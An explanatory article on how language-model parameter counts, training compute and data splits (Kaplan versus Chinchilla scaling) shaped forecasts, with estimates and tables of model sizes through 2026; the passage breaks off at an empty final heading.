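# Forecasts of AI model size and the shift to overtrained and sparse models

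## Parameters, training data and compute

Developers usually measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Until 2022 many forecasters expected the leading models to keep growing steeply, but from 2023 developers stopped enlarging them for a while and trained smaller models on far more text. Several forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and of how many copies of it could run, depended on model size, so the change may have affected them.

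### The basic quantities

A language model is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications. The entries of those matrices are its *parameters*. They start out random, and training adjusts them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Text enters and leaves the model as *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words. A token is usually estimated at three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words of web pages, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

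At each point in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The *loss* measures how bad those predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of 2.3. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because nobody can predict real text perfectly. Loss is an imperfect but fairly good proxy for usefulness because, as Brown and colleagues note, it tracks performance on many practical tasks.

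*Training* repeats one cycle many times. The model processes a batch of text (the forward pass), and the training program computes the loss. The program then works backwards through the matrices to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Inference* means running the finished model, which happens every time a chatbot answers. It needs only the forward pass, and the parameters stay fixed.

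*Compute* is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one addition or one multiplication.

### Where 6ND and 2N come from

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and processing one token at inference takes about 2N FLOP. These two rules cover most of the arithmetic behind forecasts of model size.

The simpler rule, for inference, is that a model with N parameters performs 2N operations per token. A token reaches each matrix as a list of numbers. The model multiplies each matrix entry, which is one parameter, by one number from the list and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition.

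The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, because each matrix now takes part in two multiplications. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives both from the chain rule of calculus. One multiplication shows how the loss responds to the matrix's own entries, which the program needs in order to adjust them. The other shows how the loss responds to the numbers that came into the matrix, which the program needs for the layer before. Each costs another 2N per token. So a training token costs 2N forward and 4N backward, and D tokens cost

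C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues used this formula in 2020, and the European Commission (2025) now gives it to AI companies in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which imposes legal duties based on training compute. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, which is a reasonable guide to the precision to expect.

Some of that error comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention includes direct comparisons between tokens that involve no parameters, so 6ND and 2N leave them out. The omission is about 1.4 percent for GPT-3, which handled at most 2,048 tokens at a time, according to Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula. It is no longer negligible for long texts. The textbook's estimate is that, in a model that represents each token by about 8,000 numbers, these comparisons take as much compute as the rest of the model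 once the text reaches roughly 64,000 tokens. A model that works through whole books or codebases can therefore use well over 2N operations per token.

D counts the tokens that a model processes in training, including repeats. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. GPT-3's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the available web pages, each once.

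Both rules assume a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so its *total* parameters (all that it stores) exceed its *active* parameters (those it uses on one token). For these models, N must be the active count. The flagship model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones, so using the total in either rule would overstate its compute more than tenfold.

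### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ operations, because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need about ten years to perform them.

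Running GPT-3 takes 2 × 175 billion, or 3.5 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token. That is tiny compared with the training run, but training happened once and users keep requesting more tokens. Training takes 6ND FLOP and each further token takes 2N, so inference has used as much compute as training after 3D tokens, or 900 billion for GPT-3. A popular product can process that many, and the compute used to run the model then matters at least as much as the compute used to train it.

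### Two ways to spend the same compute

Under the 6ND formula, a compute budget fixes only the product of N and D. A developer can use the same budget to train a large model on less data or a smaller model on more. In each of the table's three pairs, the two models used similar training compute but differ greatly in size.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Inference compute per token (2N) |
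|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 5.3 × 10⁹ |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 7.1 × 10⁸ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10⁹ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

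Brown and colleagues compared the top pair themselves when defending the choice to train bigger models on fewer tokens. A small version of GPT-3 had taken about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an older model an eighth of its size.

The middle pair shows the opposite pattern. Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. (An unnamed model in the Commission's guidelines has the same parameter and token counts.) Qwen3-1.7B took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3, but it has about a hundredth of the parameters, so it needs about a hundredth of the compute to process each token. After each model had processed 900 billion tokens in use, GPT-3 would have spent as much compute on inference as on training, while Qwen3-1.7B would have spent less than 1 percent of its training compute.

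That pair is a comparison of costs and can't settle which split gives the better model. Five years of improvement in data and training methods lie between the two, and Alibaba also used its larger models to help teach the small ones. Gopher and Chinchilla make a much cleaner test. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took the compute budget that their company, DeepMind, had spent on Gopher and trained a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, and it was cheaper to run as well. (They put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule comes out about an eighth too low.)

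So Gopher was too big for its training budget, but a model can also be too small. For any training budget, one split between parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss. A common rule of thumb puts it at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this split is best only if training loss is all that matters. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model with a slightly higher loss.

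Model size is therefore hard to infer from outside. When a company publishes neither N nor D, analysts can still estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, that fraction is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. This method estimates only the product 6ND, so on its own it can't distinguish GPT-3 from a model a hundredth of the size trained on a hundred times as much data.

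### Power laws

A power law has the form y = a·xᵏ, so multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. The exponent k matters most in long extrapolations, because an error in a shifts every prediction by the same factor, while an error in k compounds with each tenfold increase in x.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, as long as training data isn't the bottleneck. The exponent is about −0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95, and halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The law can't hold forever, since the loss has to level off before it reaches zero. The field mostly took the result to mean that bigger models would reliably be better, even though the gains from size were small, and Hoffmann and colleagues blame it for the run of ever larger models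 that followed.

The best model size for a given compute budget also follows a power law, but estimates of its exponent differ. Kaplan and colleagues had the best size growing as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. The difference is modest for a tenfold increase in compute, which calls for a model 5.4 times larger under the first exponent and 3.2 times larger under the second. For a millionfold increase, the figures are 24,000 and 1,000 times. Forecasts of model size over decades therefore depended heavily on the choice of exponent.

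### Three uses of model size in forecasts

Forecasters have used parameter counts for three different purposes, and a mistake about one can leave the others untouched.

Some forecasts predict model size, and growth up to 2022 made this seem reasonable. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that language models had grown by a factor of 100,000 in the four years from 2018. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), that growth reversed in 2023. Training compute kept growing, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about size and still be right about compute, if training data (D) grew enough to make up the difference.

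Other forecasts use size as an input to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. According to Epoch AI's summary, part of it starts from the processing power of the human brain and uses scaling laws to estimate training requirements. The parameter count N affects the compute estimate, 6ND, both directly and through the amount of training data D, because a larger model needs more data. If data grows in proportion to size, compute grows with the square of size, so a tenfold overestimate of N becomes a hundredfold overestimate of compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that makes the forecast date just under three years later. N here is the size a human-level model would need. The smaller models that developers build to save on inference provide some evidence about that size, but it is indirect because developers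 chose those models' sizes partly to reduce running costs.

A model's size also determines how much compute each copy needs to run, by the 2N rule. This matters for forecasts of what happens once human-level AI exists, because the number of copies that the world's chips can run determines whether it amounts to a few thousand extra workers or many millions. If a model has a tenth of the active parameters, the same compute can run ten times as many copies at the same speed, so a forecaster who assumed models that were too large would have expected too few copies.

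## Projected and actual model sizes, 2020 to 2026

Forecasts of model size can be hard to check because few early forecasters specified whether they meant total or active parameters, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept the sizes of their leading models secret since 2023. Whether a forecast is judged accurate can therefore depend on which parameters one counts and how far one trusts outside estimates.

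### Trend lines through GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. That is about a 1,500-fold increase, or nearly 40-fold a year. If growth had continued at that rate from mid-2020, a model with 100 trillion parameters would have appeared in early 2022. A projection from Microsoft's Turing-NLG to GPT-3 would have been even steeper, since Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters and GPT-3, released only about three months later, was ten times larger.

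For a while new models seemed to keep up. *Trillions of Parameters*, a news article reviewing 2021, traced the growth in model size from Google's BERT (110 million parameters) through GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and GPT-3 to Google's Switch Transformer (1.6 trillion) and WuDao 2.0 (1.75 trillion), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But Switch and WuDao are mixture-of-experts models and the earlier ones are dense, so their parameter counts aren't directly comparable. The article reported that the Switch team's best model ran about 66 percent faster than a model with a thirtieth of its parameters. It therefore probably used only a few percent of its parameters on each token. Google had already passed 600 billion total parameters in 2020 with GShard, the earliest of the sparse models compared in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

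Dense models grew much more slowly. The largest went from 175 billion parameters in 2020 (GPT-3) to 540 billion in 2022 (Google's PaLM), a threefold increase.

### The rumour of a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

*Trillions of Parameters* ends with a rumour that GPT-3's successor would have 100 trillion parameters. The best-known source of the rumour is Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. He told Wired in August 2021 that he got the figure from talking to OpenAI and that the model was several years away.

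Suppliers of AI hardware and software were already using the figure of 100 trillion parameters. Microsoft designed its ZeRO software, which spreads a model across the memory of many chips, for networks of about that size. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted models of 100 trillion parameters by 2023, without specifying whether they would be dense or sparse. The difference matters because fitting a model into memory is much easier than training it. Even on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, a dense model of that size would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 570 times GPT-3's training compute. A sparse model with the same total number of parameters could have taken a small fraction of that compute, but it would have been much less impressive.

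### Forecasts of slower growth

Some forecasters expected a slowdown. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario in which the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters. A reader objected that this meant about fourfold growth in three years, when models had just grown tenfold in three months. Kokotajlo replied that a significant slowdown in the growth of dense models was the median expectation. A rumour at the time was that GPT-4 would have 32 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo said that a dense model of that size by 2023 would be a surprise, and might move the median date for advanced AI to around 2027.

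The 100-trillion figure became the subject of a forecasting question. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) opened on 25 January 2023, with a deadline at the start of 2026. At some point in those three years, its 35 forecasters put the probability at 28 percent, with the middle half of their forecasts between 20 and 33 percent. The question is unusually clear because it specifies a dense model. The probability looks high given the compute such a model would need. A related question on the compute of the largest training runs stood at 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the 6ND rule, that budget would train a dense 100-trillion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens. Training it at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2,000 times as many.

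The forecast on a companion question, about the size of the largest machine learning model of any kind before 2030, was 1.44 quadrillion parameters.

### Inferring size from price and speed

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company withheld, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clocks, which had hit a dead end. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion total parameters for GPT-4 comes from leaks. A July 2023 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis added that the model used about 280 billion of them on each token.

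The sizes of later closed models are mostly estimates. The best known are from Erdil, who argued in December 2024 that the leading models had shrunk to around a tenth of GPT-4's size. He based this partly on the best open models at the time, which by one index of benchmark scores were Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3. These dense models had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and they outperformed the original GPT-4. For closed models, Erdil estimated size from what companies charged and how fast their models responded.

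Chips have to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each token. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can together read about 38 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte, they can read a 200-billion-parameter model at most 190 times a second and a 400-billion-parameter model half as often, which roughly limits how many tokens per second a user can get. Serving many users at once lowers the cost per token, because each reading produces a token for every user, but larger batches slow everyone down. Every model therefore has a tradeoff between speed and cost, and a bigger model is slower at any given cost per token.

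Erdil estimated from GPT-4o's speed and price that it had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. If an H200 costs $3 an hour, as Erdil assumed, each chip has to produce at least 83 tokens per second across all users to cover its cost at GPT-4o's price. Erdil then used Epoch AI's model of inference costs to compare GPT-4 with hypothetical smaller versions of it. GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at its price with a plausible markup.

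The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. The model generated about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Even the original GPT-4 might have broken even at that speed and price on a very well optimized system. Erdil estimated around 400 billion parameters by assuming that Anthropic charged well above its costs and noting that the model slowed down little on long texts.

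Both estimates have another weakness if they are read as total parameter counts. Erdil's smaller models were scaled-down copies of GPT-4, which used roughly one parameter in six on each token, according to the leaked figures. A model an eighth the size of GPT-4 would have about 35 billion active parameters. If GPT-4o had that many active parameters but was as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released two weeks after Erdil's article, it would have more than 600 billion parameters in total. The extra parameters would still take up memory and some reading time, so price and speed constrain the total, though less tightly than the active count.

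Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large the error can be. It costs $15 per million output tokens (Kimi, 2026), the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports a speed of 62 tokens per second, nearly the same as Sonnet's. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, seven times Erdil's figure for Sonnet. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). If Sonnet had 400 billion parameters in GPT-4's proportions, about 62 billion would be active, so the gap in active parameters would be much smaller. The comparison is loose because chips and markups changed between 2024 and 2026.

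Outsiders can misjudge a model's active parameter count even when they know its total parameter count. Before the technical report appeared, the article on Kimi K3 estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number. The estimate probably came from the share of experts used per token, since the model sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion. That calculation leaves out the attention layers and two shared experts, which process every token.

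### Inferring size from what a model remembers

Two newer methods estimate a model's size by testing its memory instead of using prices. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and counted how often they produced the right next word. Larger models do better because they memorize more. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense models of known size. When he left any one of them out of the fit, the curve still predicted its size to within a factor of two.

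For sparse models, the method gives only a lower bound on total parameters. All 16 bounds that Nikolić could check were correct, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. GPT-4o's bound is 111 billion, which is consistent with Erdil's estimate but also with a model several times larger. The bound for Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to the model Erdil looked at, is 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available for comparison, so the true figure may be much higher.

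Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, some as obscure as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Models can't work out such facts by reasoning, so they need parameters to store them. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among the sparse models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters. Newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, so better training methods shouldn't make the test overestimate a recent model's size.

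Li's estimates for closed models have 90 percent intervals that extend about threefold in either direction. Refusals also distort them. The estimates for Claude Opus without extended reasoning fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer version declining to answer more often. The two memory tests can also give very different results. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion parameters, while Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Nikolić treats such figures as a basis for lower bounds, but neither is reliable enough to plan around.

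Li's results imply a smaller reduction in size from GPT-4 to GPT-4o than Erdil's do. GPT-4 answered 68.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4o answered 65.4 percent, which on Li's curve makes GPT-4o only about 1.6 times smaller. The intervals are just wide enough to include Erdil's eightfold difference. A sparser GPT-4o would reconcile the two results, because it would be cheap to run but could still store many facts.

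### Sizes on record

Several companies still publish their models' sizes, most of them Chinese. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to the Qwen team's model card. Its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, had 1 trillion, according to *Alibaba Expands Qwen3 Family*. One American example is Microsoft AI, whose *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 35 billion active ones. The table's sizes for the latest open models come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

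The Grok figures come from Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he told an investment conference Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. Li's interval for Grok 4, 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, includes the 3 trillion implied by Musk's statement.

| Year | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
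|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| 2021 | WuDao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion | Disclosed |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | Rumoured |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion | – | Estimated by Erdil |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | – | Estimated by Erdil |
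| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion | – | Stated by Musk |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion (0.9 to 9.6) | – | Estimated by Li |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) | – | Estimated by Li |
| 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 1 trillion | – | Disclosed |
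| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | – | Estimated by Li |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | – | Estimated by Li |
| 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 1 trillion | 35 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Mistral's October model | 1 trillion | 52 billion | Disclosed |
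| 2026 | Meta's October model | 816 billion | 42 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Meituan's November LongCat model | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | Disclosed |

Total parameter counts fell after GPT-4, as developers turned to smaller models trained on more data, but later rose again. By 2026, the largest models with disclosed sizes had more total parameters than GPT-4 was rumoured to have.

The number of active parameters did not recover as the total did. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses about 40 percent fewer on each token. Among models with disclosed parameter counts, the active count peaked with PaLM in 2022.

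The closed models may be different. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post from 2026, assumes that a leading model of that year uses one parameter in eight. At that ratio, Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 would imply nearly 600 billion active parameters, more than PaLM had. At Kimi K3's sparsity of 27, GPT-5.5 would have about 175 billion, the same as GPT-3. GPT-5.5's total parameter count is uncertain too. The coding company Cursor describes its new model, which has about 1.5 trillion parameters, as equal in scale to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus, according to Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition*. This would put GPT-5.5 at the bottom of Li's interval. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic disclosed no parameter count even for Claude Opus 5.

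### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Result on total parameters | Result on active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-1 to GPT-3: 100 trillion by early 2022 | Over 50 times too high | Nearly 200 times too high |
| Rumour: GPT-4 has 100 trillion | About 55 times too high | About 360 times too high |
| Kokotajlo: about half a trillion in 2023 | Over 3 times too low, given GPT-4's rumoured size | About right |
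| Metaculus: 28 percent for a dense 100-trillion model before 2026 | No such model announced | Same, since the model had to be dense |
| Altman: the race for parameters is ending | Right until about 2025 | Right so far for disclosed models |
| Erdil: 80 percent that most next-generation models exceed GPT-4 | Probably right | Probably wrong |
| Erdil: 60 percent that sizes then grow less than tenfold in three years | On course | On course for disclosed models |
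| Metaculus: 1.44 quadrillion before 2030 | Open, far off course | Not what the question asks |

Kokotajlo's forecast was the most accurate of the early ones, and its score depends the most on whether total or active parameters are counted. The reply about dense models makes active parameters the fairer test. PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, and the only larger dense model to appear by the end of 2023 was PaLM-E, a slightly bigger robotics version of it. The scenario would look like a clear underestimate if it were compared with GPT-4's total parameters. But according to leaked figures, GPT-4 had ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3 and only 1.6 times as many active ones, so most of its growth came from sparsity.

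A single negative outcome doesn't refute the 28 percent forecast on Metaculus, but no model came close to the size in question. Cost and speed may be one reason. In Erdil's cost model, a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion total parameters, would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and produce only 10 to 20 tokens per second. Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would serve most customers better. Li's central estimates for the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026 mostly fall in that range.

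The forecast for 2030 would require a model more than 500 times the size of Kimi K3. The question covers every kind of machine learning model, so Facebook's recommendation system DLRM also counts. DLRM already had 12 trillion parameters in 2021, nearly all of them in lookup tables that involve very little computation. Reaching the forecast would still require a 120-fold increase over DLRM.

Erdil's first prediction, about the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4, probably came true on total parameters for most of the leading American models. Grok 4 is larger than GPT-4 by Musk's figure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are larger by Li's central estimates, though GPT-5 only narrowly. Claude Opus 4.1 is smaller, at about 850 billion, but refusals may have lowered that estimate. The two Chinese models of 2025 in the table, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max, were also smaller than GPT-4. The prediction probably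 failed on active parameters. To exceed GPT-4's 280 billion, a 3-trillion-parameter model would have to use more than one parameter in eleven, and a 2-trillion-parameter model more than one in seven, whereas Kimi K2 used one in 32.

The second prediction runs until about 2028. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.4 times that for GPT-5, and Musk planned to make Grok 5 twice the size of Grok 4. Moonshot AI's largest model grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 in total parameters and 3.2 in active parameters in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Three years of growth at either of these rates would be more than tenfold, so the prediction could still fail even though it is comfortably on course at the end of 2026.

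## How to divide compute between model size and data

Dense models stopped growing after 2022 partly because developers changed their minds about how to divide training compute between parameters and data. Until then, many had followed a rule from OpenAI that put most of any new compute into parameters. In March 2022 DeepMind published a different rule, under which parameters and training data grow in equal proportion. With 100 times GPT-3's training compute, OpenAI's rule gives a model ten times as large as DeepMind's rule does.

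### Kaplan's rule

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Since training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, the best amount of data grows only as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" because a large model learns more from each token than a small one. By this reasoning, training a small model until it stops improving wastes compute, and a developer does better to train a much larger model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10 percent above the level where it would flatten out.

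The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Developers still trained most of the large models that followed GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, even when those models had far more parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their rule would fail. The rule adds data so slowly that, with enough compute, it predicts a lower loss than their separate law for training data allows. They estimated that the two conflict at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that compute, and extending the rule to models with many trillions of parameters meant going beyond the range in which Kaplan and colleagues expected it to work.

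### Chinchilla's rule

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, they then looked up which size had reached the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the lowest point. This gave an exponent of 0.49.
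- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best split from the formula. This gave 0.46.

At an exponent of 0.5, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget, and the two methods that didn't use the formula gave a value of about 20. For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's actual 280 billion.

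Chinchilla, at the top of that range, tested this prediction. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4 percent. Its MMLU score was also higher than the 63.4 percent that a group of competitive forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023.

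The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, and it was the only one Hoffmann and colleagues made at that scale. Chinchilla was trained with a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, and its larger dataset was more likely to contain some of the test material. But these differences seem unlikely to explain why a model a quarter of the size did so much better.

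### The loss formula and its optimum

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. For a fixed compute budget C, a developer can shrink one term only by enlarging the other, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D leaves a formula in N alone:

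L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Taking the derivative and multiplying by N gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side is the benefit of the same percentage increase in data. If one were larger, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute towards it. Solving for the best N gives

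N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

So the exponent on compute depends only on α and β. If they are equal, the exponent is 0.5. If β is smaller than α, extra data improves the loss more slowly, and the developer has to put more of the new compute into data to keep the two sides equal.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit using a chart in the original paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's color. They recovered 245 runs, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again.

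| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original constants fit the data poorly and contradicted the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues have since confirmed that one cause was averaging the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The exponent's reported range, from 0.454 to 0.455, should have raised doubts, because a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs to justify.

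The correction supports the rule of 20. For Gopher's budget, the new constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly matching Chinchilla's numbers. A forecaster who used the original constants would have predicted models that were too small.

The formula also shows that moderate errors in model size raise the loss only slightly. With the corrected constants, an optimally sized model would need about 16 percent less compute to match the loss of a model half or twice the best size for its compute. Halving the size at fixed compute quadruples the tokens per parameter, so a developer can save on inference by training a smaller model on 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20, with little increase in loss. The small differences in loss also make the exact optimum hard to measure.

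### An example: 100 times GPT-3's compute

A compute budget 100 times GPT-3's is 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Kaplan's exponent, the model should have about 5 trillion parameters, which is 100^0.73, or 29, times as many as GPT-3. The budget is then enough to train it on about 1 trillion tokens, or 0.2 per parameter.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. Setting this equal to the budget gives about 510 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

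The exponents explain only part of the tenfold difference. Between GPT-3's budget and one 100 times larger, Kaplan's exponent multiplies the size by 29 and Chinchilla's by 10, which accounts for a factor of about three. The rest comes from the starting point, since GPT-3 should have had about 51 billion parameters by the 20-token rule and was more than three times too large. PaLM, the largest dense language model of 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That budget would have suited a model of about 140 billion parameters, so PaLM was nearly four times too large.

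By the corrected formula, the 5-trillion-parameter model would do no better than a well-proportioned model trained with a fifth of the compute. The real penalty could be larger, because the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and much higher losses than other models with similar compute.

### Why the rules differed

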